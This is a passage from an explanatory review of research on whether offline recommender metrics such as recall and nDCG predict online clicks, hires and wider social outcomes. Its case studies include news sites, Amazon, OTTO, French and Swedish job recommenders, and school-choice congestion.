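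Most researchers also don't know the probabilities. They can estimate them from an item's popularity, but this requires strong assumptions. One method Jeunen describes unrealistically assumes that an item has the same probability for every user and that recommending it doesn't affect whether people interact with it.

Many recommenders display only the items with the highest predicted scores. Each item's probability of being shown is then either 0 or 1, and weighting can't make up for the items that were never shown. If the old recommender never showed a third story, the log contains no clicks on it to reweight and no information about how readers would have responded. This is a serious problem when judging whether a new recommender would help overlooked employers or job-seekers.

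Recommending several items at once makes the problem worse. Maksai, Garcin and Faltings tried a related method in *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics* (2015), using a log of random recommendations from the news site swissinfo.ch. They kept only the events in which the random choice matched what another recommender would have shown. With about 200 candidate stories, this left 266 of 55,587 logged events. The estimated click rates still followed much the same pattern over time as the real ones. But there are about 8 million ways to fill three positions, so almost no full lists would match. They tried estimating clicks on the third story alone, but this also failed because readers' responses to it depended on the two stories above.

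Off-policy evaluation works better when a platform randomizes part of its display and records the probabilities, as Netflix did in the homepage study by Guo and colleagues. Jeunen cites an earlier study of music playlists where such probabilities were recorded and the corrected scores correlated with the results of a series of A/B tests. Jeunen adds that the setting was idealized and the method may not transfer to other domains.

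Weighting corrects for what the old recommender displayed but doesn't change the reward being estimated, so if the reward is a click, even a perfect estimate predicts only clicks.

### News sites and simulations, 2014–2020

Some of the earliest comparisons with live results came from news. In *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* (2014), Garcin, Faltings and colleagues found that recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy offline and the worst with live readers. A recommender that adapted to what each reader was doing during the visit raised the click-through rate (the share of recommendations that people click) by up to 35%. Maksai and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that many people read popular stories, so predicting that they will is usually accurate, but most readers have already come across those stories elsewhere.

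Maksai and colleagues then looked for offline metrics that would predict performance better. Besides accuracy, they measured diversity (how much the recommended items differ), coverage (how much of the catalogue the system ever recommends) and serendipity (whether items are both unexpected and useful). They used all four kinds of metric to predict the click-through rate in each ten-minute interval. On swissinfo.ch, predictions from accuracy alone had a larger average error (0.00050) than assuming that the rate never changed (0.00046). Combining all four reduced the error to 0.00020.

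The combination also did best among the simple models on two other news datasets. On one of them, from the French site lepoint.fr, accuracy alone was clearly better than assuming a constant rate. The best weights differed between sites and algorithms. The researchers fitted a separate model for each recommender, so the results show mainly that offline metrics can track the rise and fall of one system's clicks, which is easier than choosing between systems.

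By 2020, researchers were using simulations to find out why offline and online results diverge. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) tested eleven recommenders, from random guessing to neural networks, in six simulated environments. The researchers set the simulated users' preferences, so the results depend on how well these users represent real people. They scored each system offline, then let it make recommendations and retrain on the ratings it received. In all six environments, systems with higher offline nDCG tended to get higher average ratings, but beyond a certain point, further gains in nDCG improved ratings little.

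This is evidence that offline scores can work, but the conditions were favourable. Krauth and colleagues drew their initial ratings at random from all pairs of users and items, so no earlier recommender had influenced the data. They did this to study other effects without the exposure problem, which ordinary logs have.

Even in the simulation, offline scores did not always predict performance. Recommending the most popular items scored about the same offline as recommending items at random. But when exposure to a topic made users like it more, the popular items got much better ratings than the random ones, because the recommendations had shifted users' tastes towards a few topics. This advantage disappeared when Krauth and colleagues held users' preferences fixed.

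### Live shops and services, 2023–2026

*Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric* (Kasalický, Alves and Kordík, 2023) used five live commercial services, including a pet shop, a fashion shop and a video-streaming service. Each service ran five versions of the same basic recommender for 18 days, with users divided equally among them. The researchers measured how often the version with the highest recall also had the highest click-through rate. This happened 12.9% of the time with ordinary recall, less than the 20% expected from picking a version at random. It happened 34.3% of the time with a modified form of recall that accounted for the order of each user's events and penalized popular items.

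These percentages correspond to 9 and 24 successes in 70 comparisons, so even the best version chose the wrong recommender about two times in three. The 70 comparisons also provide less evidence than that number suggests, because the researchers tried 14 list lengths on each of the five services, and results for the same service at different lengths are closely related. They also picked the best penalty for popularity after seeing the results. The study gives some support to both corrections, but five services are too few to establish that ordinary recall is worse than chance.

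The most favourable result comes from product search rather than recommendation. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking systems at Amazon. For each pair, shoppers saw a single list that merged the two rankings, and the researchers measured which system led to more purchases. They then scored the systems with 36 offline metrics on about two million past searches. Most of these metrics treated the products people had bought as the correct answers.

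The best metrics correctly predicted the winner in 97% of the 101 pairs with a statistically significant difference in purchases, and in 94% of all 114 pairs. For nDCG, this means it was right on 9 of the 13 pairs that were too close to separate online, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Offline scores were therefore very good at detecting differences large enough for an experiment to confirm.

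What counted as a correct answer mattered more than which formula was used. When Wang and colleagues replaced actual purchases with an estimated probability of purchase, corrected for a product's position on the page, agreement fell to between 62% and 78%. The correction may not have caused the drop, because the two kinds of answer differ in other ways too. Still, a score that seems more principled can be worse at predicting what a company sells.

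*Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) describes a way to find useful offline metrics that takes less effort. For the German shopping site OTTO, Wilm and Normann trained one model that could shift its emphasis between items people would click and items they would order. They randomly assigned users to five settings of this model for two weeks in 2024 and collected about 26.5 million impressions, or displays of recommendations. A 1% rise in recall at 20 was associated with a 0.9% rise in the click-through rate and a 0.2% fall in the conversion rate, the share of clicks that led to an order.

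Wilm and Normann combined recall with a second offline metric, the share of correctly predicted clicks that ended in an order. The product of the two predicted the number of units sold, and OTTO sold more overall with settings that had higher recall. Although the number of impressions was huge, they all came from only five settings of one model. Recall tracked clicks across those settings, but the experiment doesn't show that recall would correctly rank five unrelated recommenders.

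The 2026 study by Parajuli and colleagues gives reason for caution about applying such results to public datasets. It varied the list length, the set of candidate items and the definition of a relevant item, and no combination worked best throughout. The study did not directly test online performance.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because researchers measure success differently. Amazon's 97% is the rate of picking the better of two systems, where guessing would get 50%. The 34% from Kasalický and colleagues is the rate of picking the best of five. Krauth and colleagues report correlations, which can be high even if the offline score ranks the wrong system first.

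The differences between shopping and news probably matter too. A shopper who searches for a kettle has stated a need, and past purchases after the same search are good evidence of what meets it. Visitors to a news site haven't asked for a particular story, and yesterday's popular story is old by today. They can also find the main stories without help. Hidasi and Czapp consider predicting behaviour a satisfactory basis for offline tests because it "loosely correlates" with online performance, but the correlation is probably weakest where people easily find the popular items themselves.

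Similar systems may also be easier to compare offline. OTTO's five settings used the same model and training data, so any bias in the log probably affected them similarly. Maksai and colleagues compared three very different methods on swissinfo.ch (random choice, popularity and a model of the reader's current visit), and a bias towards popular stories helped one of them far more than the others. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so these explanations are all tentative.

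A company can deal with this uncertainty by checking its offline scores against its own past experiments, as Amazon did. If the scores and experiments have agreed on a hundred earlier comparisons, the company can reasonably use the scores to decide which similar systems to test next. Academic researchers with a public dataset usually can't run this check, and agreement on someone else's platform is a poor substitute. Small offline improvements are especially weak evidence of better performance online. Hidasi and Czapp write that small differences in offline metrics don't translate into any change online, and the diminishing returns in the simulations of Krauth and colleagues are consistent with this.

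### From clicks to social outcomes

Even if a job site matched Amazon's result, and the recommender with higher recall got more clicks 97% of the time, its operators still wouldn't know which recommender led to more employment. This is partly because clicks include those on vacancies that people would have found anyway. Kasalický and colleagues, for instance, counted a recommendation as successful if the user interacted with the item within ten minutes, even if they didn't reach it through the recommendation.

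OTTO's results also show that a recommender can raise clicks while lowering the share of clicks that lead to an order. Sales still went up at OTTO because clicks rose by more than that share fell. On a job site, the equivalent of an order is a hire, which depends on the employer as well as the applicant. If a new recommender raised clicks by 9% and lowered the share that led to a hire by 2%, hires would rise by about 7%. If that share fell by 15%, hires would fall by about 7%. Recall and clicks would have gone up by the same amount in both cases, so only data on hires could distinguish them.

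## What happens when job recommenders are judged by employment?

France's public employment service, France Travail, records who applies for vacancies on its site and who gets the jobs. Researchers working with the service used these records to build Vadore, a system that recommends vacancies to job-seekers. They scored it by recall, using jobs that people got as the held-out items, so the score is about as close to employment as an offline score can be. Bied and colleagues then compared Vadore with other recommenders in two experiments, but these recorded too few hires to show which system helped more people find work. Larger trials in Sweden and France detected small effects on employment.

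### How Vadore learns from past hires

Vadore gives each pair of job-seeker and vacancy a score, using their locations, the skills involved and other details such as experience, wages and the text of the advert. It learns from people who found work. For each of them, the training data contain the vacancy they filled and a random selection of others that were open in the same week. Training reduces this penalty, added up over all such comparisons:

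penalty = max(0, score of the other vacancy − score of the filled vacancy + margin)

The penalty is zero when the job the person got outscores the alternative by at least the margin, a fixed number the researchers choose.

The original version, Vadore.0, scores every open vacancy in this way. Vadore.2 re-ranks the top 1,000 using more detailed comparisons, such as whether the wage meets the person's minimum. It also learns from applications, which are more common than hires (1.29 million versus 242,000 in the data from one French region).

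Bied, Nathan and colleagues tested both versions in *Toward Job Recommendation for All* (2023), using weeks left out of the training data. For each person who found work in those weeks, they checked whether the job was among the top k of about 70,000 vacancies. They also tested XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, after training it on the same hires.

| System | Recall at 10 | Recall at 100 |
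|---|---|---|
| Vadore.0 | 0.229 | 0.538 |
| XGBoost | 0.268 | 0.589 |
| Vadore.2 | 0.301 | 0.632 |

Ten vacancies picked at random would include the right one about once in 7,000 attempts, so all three systems predict hires well.

A recommender can also rely on what people say they want. Bied and colleagues built one that imitates the employment service's existing system. It compares each vacancy with the job-seeker's registered search criteria, giving about a third of the weight each to occupation and skills, a tenth to location, and less to wages, hours and other details. In an earlier test on hires from 2019, its recall at 100 was about 0.05, against about 0.58 for Vadore.0, so anyone choosing between them by recall would have picked Vadore.0.

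These scores leave out job-seekers who stayed unemployed, because they have no hire to hold out, although they are presumably the people an employment service most wants to help. As in many offline tests, people also made the held-out choices without the recommender's help, and the training data included weeks later than some of those in the test.

Separate recall scores for women and men are a poor measure of equal access to jobs. Vadore's recall at 10 was slightly higher for women (0.31) than for men (0.29), yet the jobs it recommended to women paid about 0.7% less and were about 18 percentage points less likely to be full-time. These differences partly reflect what women and men were looking for. When Bied and colleagues compared women and men with similar qualifications and search criteria, the gap in full-time work fell to about 7 points, while the wage gap barely changed. This comparison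 left out about a third of job-seekers, mostly in fields dominated by one sex. Actual hires had a similar wage gap and a larger gap in full-time work. A system that reproduces such gaps can still have high recall, because the hires that count as correct answers contain them too.

### When is a vacancy worth recommending?

A recommender trained on hires favours jobs that people can get, while one that uses search criteria favours jobs they say they want. The two rankings differ greatly. On average, the vacancy that Vadore.0 ranked first for a person came 2,027th in the search-criteria ranking, and the top vacancy by search criteria came 4,403rd in Vadore.0's ranking.

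Bied and colleagues use a model of job search to work out how a recommender should combine the two. Suppose that getting a job would improve someone's welfare by G, compared with continuing to search. Applying costs k in time and effort, a rejection costs R in disappointment, and an application succeeds with probability p. The expected gain from applying is then:

pG − (1 − p)R − k = p × [G + R − (k + R)/p]

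The expression in square brackets is the surplus, and the person applies if it is positive. As p falls, (k + R)/p rises, so a job has to be more attractive to justify a less promising application.

People with similar records have different tastes, so the recommender can't know the surplus exactly. The model splits it into a predictable part, Δ, and a random part, ε. If the surplus is negative, the person ignores the vacancy and gains nothing. The average value of showing it is therefore:

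value = p × average of max(Δ + ε, 0)

To calculate this average, the model assumes that ε follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly thicker tails than the normal curve. With suitable units, the probability of applying, a, and the average surplus, counting ignored vacancies as zero, are:

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

average of max(Δ + ε, 0) = log(1 + e^Δ)

The second formula comes from adding up the probability that Δ + ε exceeds t, over every positive value of t. The first formula implies that 1 − a = 1 / (1 + e^Δ), so log(1 + e^Δ) is the same as −log(1 − a). Substituting this into the value of showing the vacancy gives the welfare index:

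index = p × [−log(1 − a)]

An employment service can estimate both p and a from its records of applications and hires, without measuring anyone's welfare directly. The index can rank vacancies differently from both the chance of an application, a, and the chance of a hire, p × a, as the four invented vacancies below show.

| Vacancy | p | a | Chance of a hire | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.006 | 0.0071 |
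| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0105 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.0347 |
| D | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.026 | 0.0274 |

A recommender that ranks jobs by applications selects A over B because people are three times as likely to apply for A. A recommender that ranks them by the index selects B because an application for B is five times as likely to succeed. This disagreement is an example of the inversion problem.

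D ranks slightly above C by hires but below it on the index. Half of the people who see C would apply for it, which suggests that it offers applicants a larger surplus. In the model, the average surplus among applicants is −log(1 − a)/a, or 1.39 for C and 1.05 for D, so a hire at C is worth about a third more than a hire at D.

That last figure depends on the logistic curve. Bied and colleagues show that applicants' average surplus rises with *a* for a broad class of distributions, but the rate depends on which distribution they assume. The index also covers only job-seekers' welfare, not that of employers or anyone who loses a job to a better-informed applicant.

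### Two experiments by email

In March 2022, Bied and colleagues emailed 102,314 job-seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region with a link to ten recommended vacancies. The 18,947 people who opened the list and agreed to take part had been randomly assigned to one of five systems: Vadore.0, the search-criteria system and three mixtures of the two. The half-and-half mixture took vacancies that either system ranked highly, kept the half with the best hiring scores and sorted those by search criteria.

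People clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies recommended by the search-criteria system. The click rate was 0.46 percentage points higher for Vadore.0 and 0.64 points higher for the half-and-half mixture. Participants also gave ratings out of ten to their top two vacancies. These averaged 4.17 for the search-criteria system, and were 0.15 points higher for Vadore.0 and 0.24 points higher for the mixture. Applications were rare, at about 0.45% of recommendations for the search-criteria system. The rate for Vadore.0 was 0.07 percentage points higher, which was only weak evidence of a difference.

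Vadore.0's recall at 100 had been more than ten times as high as the search-criteria system's, but it earned only about a tenth more clicks. Recall therefore ranked the two systems correctly on clicks but greatly exaggerated the difference. The researchers did not publish recall for the mixtures, so the published figures could not be used to predict that a mixture would get the most clicks. The experiment showed nothing about employment, because only three people got a job that it had recommended to them.

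In June 2023, Bied and colleagues ran a second experiment. They invited 150,000 job-seekers, and 30,973 took part. The experiment compared six systems. Two were from the first experiment, the search-criteria system and Vadore.0, which was retrained on newer data. The four new ones were Vadore.2, XGBoost, an equal mixture of Vadore.2 and the search-criteria system, and a system that predicts applications. The table gives each system's difference from the search-criteria system, and its recall from the 2023 paper where available.

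| System | Recall at 10 | Clicks per 100 recommendations | Applications per 100 | Rating out of ten | Hires per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vadore.0 | 0.229 | +0.75 | +0.09 | +0.30 | +0.02 |
| XGBoost | 0.268 | +1.00 | +0.22 | +0.40 | +1.01 |
| Vadore.2 | 0.301 | +1.17 | +0.29 | +0.64 | +0.00 |
| Half Vadore.2, half search criteria | – | +1.14 | +0.22 | +0.58 | +1.06 |
| Application-based | – | +1.28 | +0.38 | +0.80 | +0.73 |

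Job-seekers applied for about twice as many vacancies when Vadore.2 or the application-based system chose them as when the search-criteria system did.

Offline recall put Vadore.0, XGBoost and Vadore.2 in the same order as clicks, applications and ratings did, although the differences between Vadore.0 and XGBoost could be due to chance. The application-based system is a partial exception. It got the most clicks and applications and the best ratings, but what is probably a close relative of it, a component of Vadore that had learned from both hires and applications, had a recall at 10 of only 0.284 in the 2023 paper, lower than Vadore.2's.

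Hire rates did not follow the same order. Vadore.2 had the highest recall, but its recommendations led to hires at almost the same rate as the search-criteria system's. The mixture had the highest hire rate, more than three times the search-criteria system's, but even that difference was significant only at the 10% level. At about 0.4 to 1.5 hires per 10,000 recommendations, the experiment's 309,730 recommendations can have produced only a few dozen hires. The experiment therefore can't show whether recall predicts hiring, even though recall had been calculated from hires in the offline tests.

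### Comparing the systems on the welfare index

Bied and colleagues used the welfare index to compare the systems because they had so few hires. They estimated p from the outcomes of applications in the second experiment and estimated a from which vacancies people applied for, using the systems' own scores as predictors. They then calculated the average index for each system's recommendations. For comparison, they also identified the ten vacancies that would have had the highest index for each person.

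| System | Estimated p | Estimated a | Index × 10,000 | Share of the best possible index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search criteria | 0.43% | 0.25% | 0.32 | 24% |
| XGBoost | 1.14% | 0.49% | 0.83 | 61% |
| Vadore.0 | 1.38% | 0.44% | 0.85 | 63% |
| Half Vadore.2, half search criteria | 1.54% | 0.55% | 0.99 | 73% |
| Application-based | 1.36% | 0.68% | 1.12 | 83% |
| Vadore.2 | 1.87% | 0.60% | 1.22 | 91% |
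| Best possible list | 1.94% | 0.66% | 1.35 | 100% |

The application-based system reaches 83% of the best possible index without using any information about hires, and Bied and colleagues call the remaining gap modest. In these data, applicants often had a reasonable chance at the vacancies that attracted applications. The estimated p for the application-based system was about three times as high as for the search-criteria system, so choices like the one between A and B did limited damage.

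Conflicts like the one between C and D hardly arose. When a is small, the index is approximately p × a × (1 + a/2). With a below 1%, the last factor is less than 1.005, so ranking by the index is almost the same as ranking by the chance of a hire. Bied and colleagues warn that ranking by applications could do much worse where recommendations influence what people apply for more strongly.

The ranking of the systems is less certain than the paper's narrow margins of error suggest. Only Vadore.2's score had a statistically significant relation to whether an application succeeded, so the estimate of p relies heavily on it, and a system that ranks vacancies by that score will tend to do well on the index. XGBoost's score was not among the predictors, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Bied and colleagues estimated the index on half of the participants and compared systems on the other half.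 This guards against fitting random noise, but the index can still favour the system whose score went into the estimate.

The observed hires don't confirm Vadore.2's advantage either. According to the estimates, its recommendations were almost four times as likely to lead to a hire as those of the search-criteria system, but in the experiment the two systems' hiring rates were nearly equal. The margin of error is about one hire per 10,000 recommendations in either direction, so the data are consistent with both the estimated advantage and no advantage.

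There is better evidence for the behaviour that the model assumes. Bied and colleagues pooled both experiments and used the random assignment to separate the effects of the two scores. Job-seekers were more likely to apply for vacancies that matched their search criteria and for vacancies where their predicted chance of success was higher. This supports using both scores in a recommender, but it doesn't establish that the index measures how much better off people are, because the model also assumes that they know their chances and don't become choosier when they get good recommendations.

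Neither experiment had a group that received no recommendations, so they can't show whether any of the lists was better than none. They counted only hires at recommended vacancies, and some of the people hired might otherwise have found another job. The participants were the roughly one in five invited job-seekers who opened a single email. The model also leaves out congestion, since p stays fixed however many people receive the same recommendation. The public registry entry for the second experiment, Bied (2025), *Designing Job Recommendation Algorithms for Job Seekers*, is dated more than two years after the emails went out, so it protects less against choosing outcomes after the fact than a plan filed in advance would.

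### A national trial in Sweden

To find out whether recommendations raise employment, researchers need a comparison group that receives none and job records for everyone in the study. *How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023) reports a trial that had both. The researchers ran it with the Swedish public employment service from April 2021 to March 2022 on Platsbanken, the country's largest job board, which carries almost all advertised vacancies. The trial covered 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies.

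The recommender was an ordinary collaborative-filtering system that learned only from clicks. It assigned 128 numbers to each user and each vacancy, chosen so that multiplying a user's numbers by a vacancy's and adding the results reproduced the record of who had clicked on what. People received recommendations if they had clicked on at least three vacancies in the past 30 days. The system had no information about their previous jobs, because the employment service interpreted data protection law as ruling out the use of official registers for everyday recommendations. The researchers could use registers for the evaluation, so they were able to follow the employment of users who had registered with the service.

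The researchers randomized users and vacancies separately. Users in the treatment group saw personal recommendations on the site, while the control group saw the usual pages. Only vacancies in the treatment group could appear in the recommendations. The researchers also divided Sweden into small labour markets by area and skill level and left some out entirely, so they could check whether people who received recommendations were taking jobs from those who didn't.

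Users in the treatment group clicked 44% more on recommended vacancies and about 1% less on all others, so their total clicks rose by only 0.4%. These rounded figures imply that recommended vacancies would otherwise have received about 31 of every 1,000 clicks. Recommended vacancies gained about 14 clicks and the others lost about 10, so most of the gain came from clicks that would have gone to other vacancies.

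In the 2023 version of the paper, employment over the six months after a user's first recommendations was 0.65% higher in the treatment group. A later version, *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?* by Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, puts the increase at 0.6%. If 500 of every 1,000 people would otherwise have had a job, a 0.6% increase means about 3 more people employed. The gain per user is small, but showing a list on an existing website costs little and can reach millions of people.

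A system trained to predict clicks, with no information about hires, therefore helped some people find work. This is evidence that predictive relevance can have social value. However, the trial compared one recommender with none, so it can't show whether a system with higher recall would have raised employment further. The 44% increase in clicks was also a poor guide to the size of the employment effect.

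### Applications, success rates and competition

The Swedish researchers also used 59 million recommendations to examine what happened to each pair of user and recommended vacancy. In the 2023 version, recommending a vacancy to someone made them 10% more likely to work for that employer. Part of this effect came from people taking a recommended job instead of another that the system had selected for them but could not show, because that vacancy was in the control group. After allowing for this switching, Le Barbanchon and colleagues estimated that employment in the jobs selected for a user rose by about 2%. They split this increase into three parts.

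| Channel | Contribution to employment in the selected jobs |
|---|---|
| More applications | +3.1 percentage points |
| Lower success rate of the extra applications | −1.0 |
| Congestion | −0.05 |
| Net effect | about +2 |

The recommendations increased applications for these jobs by 9%. If the extra applications had succeeded as often as the others, employment in these jobs would have risen by 3.1%. The extra applications succeeded less often, because people had already been applying for the jobs they were most likely to get, and this reduced the gain by about a third.

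Le Barbanchon and colleagues measured congestion by looking at users in the control group, who saw no recommendations. These users applied equally often for vacancies in the treatment and control groups, but were 1.5% less likely to get the ones the system recommended to other people. The researchers estimated that this competition reduced the net effect by only about 0.05 percentage points.

The comparison between labour markets gave a result in the same direction, with no sign that recommendations displaced many workers. But vacancies in the treatment group received 2% more applications without a significant rise in hiring. Firms with more of these vacancies didn't grow significantly faster either. The trial therefore provides better evidence that recommendations helped the people who saw them than that they increased total employment.

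The split comes from a version marked as preliminary, so its exact numbers may not hold. Le Barbanchon and colleagues later lowered their estimate of how much a recommendation raises the chance of working for a particular employer from 10% to 5%. They still found limited congestion, and they also found larger employment effects for unemployed people and those with less education. This matters for a service that wants to reduce inequality as well as raise average employment.

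In the 2023 version, the effects were larger when the recommended vacancy was less popular, whereas ordinary recall favours popular items. The effects were also larger when recommendations widened someone's search, especially to places further away. The later version instead emphasizes recommendations that widen the range of occupations. Recall would probably count both kinds of vacancy as misses.

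### Sending job-seekers to firms that are likely to hire

Many firms hire without advertising. La Bonne Boîte, a French public website launched in 2015, uses official records to predict which firms will hire, whether or not they have posted a vacancy. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, tested personal recommendations from this site on about 800,000 job-seekers. They emailed about 500,000 of them links to specific firms and compared this group with the other 300,000.

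Before the trial, the researchers checked the site's predictions against the number of people each firm hired over the next six months. On a logarithmic scale, the predictions explained 37% of the variation between firms. The researchers then chose recommendations to maximize expected employment across the whole group. Their model favoured firms with strong hiring prospects, allowed for the difficulty of changing occupation and limited how many people it sent to the same firm.

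The emails raised the rate at which people found short-term jobs by 1%. The additional hires were at firms covered by La Bonne Boîte, and hiring elsewhere didn't change, so people were not simply swapping one employer for another. A recommendation raised a job-seeker's chance of joining the recommended firm by 18%. That percentage is much larger than the 1% rise in job finding, but it applies to a chance that is tiny to begin with.

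An application to a recommended firm was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one to the average firm on the site. But in a survey, job-seekers reported applying to about 7% of the recommended firms, and Behaghel and colleagues inferred that the emails had raised this share by only 1 percentage point. They also estimated that about one in 143 of the extra applications led to a job. On those figures, 10,000 recommendations would produce about 100 extra applications and 0.7 hires.

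Better predictions of which firms will hire would raise the success rate of those 100 applications but wouldn't affect the other 9,900 recommendations, because those people may already have planned to apply to the firm or may not have wanted to work there. A score that measures only how well a system predicts hiring doesn't measure whether its recommendations change where people apply.

The success rate of applications also varied widely. Applications to firms with above-median predicted hiring succeeded 3.4 times as often as those to other firms on the site. Applicants were 1.5 times as likely to succeed in their own occupation as in a neighbouring one. This complicates the Swedish finding about wider searches, because a wider search can uncover jobs people had missed but may also send them to employers who prefer more experienced applicants. Behaghel and colleagues tried to measure congestion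 by varying how many job-seekers they sent to each firm. So few people applied that the estimates were imprecise, although they suggested that success rates fall as applications rise.

### Other trials, and a larger test of Vadore

In a trial described in an article from the Aix-Marseille School of Economics (AMSE), Ben Dhia and colleagues tested a private French platform that combined personal recommendations on where to search with advice on how to search. Behaghel and colleagues report that encouraging people to use it had no effect on employment. In a smaller trial with just over 1,250 participants, Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025) compared recommendations based on people's past jobs with those based on an assessment of their skills. Both tended to increase job finding, and the skill-based recommendations worked particularly well for people with little experience whose last job had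 been a poor match.

These trials differ in what they recommended, to whom and how often, so their results can't show which of these features affected employment. None of them compared recall with employment for several recommenders in the same population, as a test of predictive validity would require.

Vadore's developers have since begun a trial that comes closer. Nathan (2025), in *Testing Recommender System with jobseekers in France*, sets out a plan to send some job-seekers ten vacancies a week, five of them the best available and five chosen from those they haven't seen before. The outcomes include employment, earnings, time spent unemployed and whether a job lasts more than six months. The trial divides Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes into 3,060 small labour markets and assigns a quarter of them to each of these groups:

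- nobody receives recommendations from the trial
- 25% of job-seekers receive recommendations from Vadore
- 90% receive recommendations from Vadore
- 25% receive recommendations from the employment service's existing system

Comparing the 25% and 90% groups should show whether Vadore becomes less useful as more people receive its recommendations. The Vadore project's web page, *Using Data to Improve Job Search*, describes the trial as under way, and the trial's registered end date is 31 December 2026.

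The two groups with 25% coverage will provide the most direct evidence on recall. They differ in which system chooses the vacancies, and the researchers' imitation of the existing system had less than a tenth of Vadore.0's recall at 100. The existing system itself is stricter than the imitation. In the June 2023 experiment it found no vacancies for 15% of job-seekers and fewer than ten for about half, so a difference in employment could also come from how many people each system serves.

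## Can good predictions for each person produce a bad result for the group?

A job recommender can predict correctly which vacancy suits each user and still help almost nobody, if it sends them all to the same one. Recall at k doesn't measure this problem, because it scores each user's list separately and then averages the scores. Recommendations can also affect the group by changing who knows whom, what people post, and what data the recommender learns from next.

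Some of these effects have better evidence than others. Researchers have studied competition for jobs and school places in real markets, and LinkedIn has run large experiments on which new connections lead to jobs. The findings below that networks grow more unequal and that users' choices grow more alike come from simulations. The argument that ranking changes what people post comes from a commentary without new data.

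### Fifty applicants for one vacancy

Suppose 50 job-seekers use the same site, and one hospital vacancy is the best match for all of them. Each would have an 80% chance of getting it if they were the only applicant. Each person also has a 50% chance of getting one other vacancy, which is different for everyone. All 50 opened the hospital's advert last month, and the experimenter uses that click as each person's only held-out item.

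If the same hospital vacancy is the best match for each of 50 job seekers, a recommender that shows each person one vacancy gets a perfect score by showing them all that one. If all 50 apply, the hospital hires one and rejects 49. Another recommender might send one person to the hospital and the rest to their second-best vacancies.

| | Hospital vacancy for everyone | A different vacancy for each person |
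|---|---|---|
| Precision at 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Recall at 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Expected hires | 1 | 25.3 |

The individual predictions were correct. Each person had an 80% chance when applying alone, but the average chance fell to 2% once everyone applied.

Because of interference, a small pilot would miss the problem. Multiplying one user's 80% chance by 50 users would predict 40 hires. Write Y(list, share) for the average outcome of people who get a certain list when a certain share of everyone else has the new recommender. The two quantities are:

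what a small pilot estimates = Y(new, 0) − Y(old, 0)

what the site needs to know = Y(new, 1) − Y(old, 0)

A test that gives the new recommender to half of all users can also be misleading. If those users take jobs that the other half would have got, the difference in outcomes between the two groups overstates the benefit.

Real markets are less extreme, because many people ignore recommendations and some employers hire several people at once. The national trial in Sweden found only limited congestion.

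### Spreading recommendations over more vacancies

Mashayekhi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *ReCon*, measure congestion by how unevenly a recommender distributes vacancies. When each user sees one vacancy, and sᵢ is the share of users who see vacancy i, the formula is:

congestion = (sum of sᵢ × log sᵢ) / log(number of vacancies)

The result is 0 if everyone sees the same vacancy and −1 if all vacancies appear equally often. In the hospital example, the first recommender scores 0 and the second almost −1.

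ReCon reduces congestion while the recommender is being trained. It uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that finds the cheapest way to move goods from one set of places to another. Here the method shares out job-seekers evenly among vacancies, and pairing a person with a vacancy is cheap if the recommender gives that pair a high score. Training then raises the scores of the pairs in this plan and lowers the others. A weight, λ, sets how much the plan matters compared with predicting the log:

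training objective = prediction error + λ × congestion penalty

Mashayekhi and colleagues tested ReCon on ten days of applications from VDAB, the Flemish employment service, and ten days from the job site CareerBuilder. Any loss in nDCG depended on the weight λ. With some values of λ, ReCon spread vacancies more evenly while its nDCG stayed almost the same as the original model's or improved.

This was an offline test, so it can't show whether ReCon would lead to more hires. The researchers also kept only job-seekers and vacancies with at least four applications, which left out the most neglected vacancies. A fall in nDCG would not necessarily have been a loss, since the better recommender in the hospital example has a precision of only 0.02. ReCon gives every vacancy the same share of exposure, but a warehouse hiring 40 people can use more applicants than a dentist hiring one receptionist,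 so perfectly even exposure isn't the right target.

### High school places in New York

Students in New York City apply to high school by ranking programmes from a list of more than 900, and a central algorithm assigns each student to one. The city also tells applicants their estimated chance of an offer from each programme, where "High" means at least 99%. Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, worked with the city to recommend high-performing programmes to students from middle schools that send few students to such programmes.

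Chiang and colleagues used applications from 2024–25 to simulate the obvious approach of recommending every such programme that is near the student's home and where the student's chance is High. They assumed that a fixed share of students would rank one recommended programme first. Because these students acted on the estimates, the estimates stopped being accurate at some programmes. When the share was 20%, the acceptance rate among students with High chances fell below 80% at 7 of the 56 programmes. When it was 50%, this happened at 15 programmes.

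The students with the fewest options fared worst. Among students who followed a recommendation, 52% of those with only one suitable programme nearby got a place in it, compared with 91% of those with at least five.

To prevent this, the researchers capped the number of students who could get a recommendation for each programme. They ran the assignment algorithm repeatedly to find the highest caps that kept acceptance rates above a target. They then distributed the recommendations so that as many students as possible got at least one before anyone got a second. The table shows the simulated results when 20% of students follow a recommendation.

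| Method | Recommendations | Students who receive any | Acceptance rate | Students placed in a recommended programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every suitable programme | 26,325 | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Caps only | 16,175 | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| Caps, spread over more students | 16,175 | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

The last method made 39% fewer recommendations than the first and placed 9% more students. Among students with one suitable programme nearby, the acceptance rate rose from 52% to 76%.

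This simulation has a firmer basis than most because the rules for assigning places are known. Given the students' rankings, it reproduced 98.2% of the real assignments for 2024–25. But the researchers had to guess how students would respond to recommendations.

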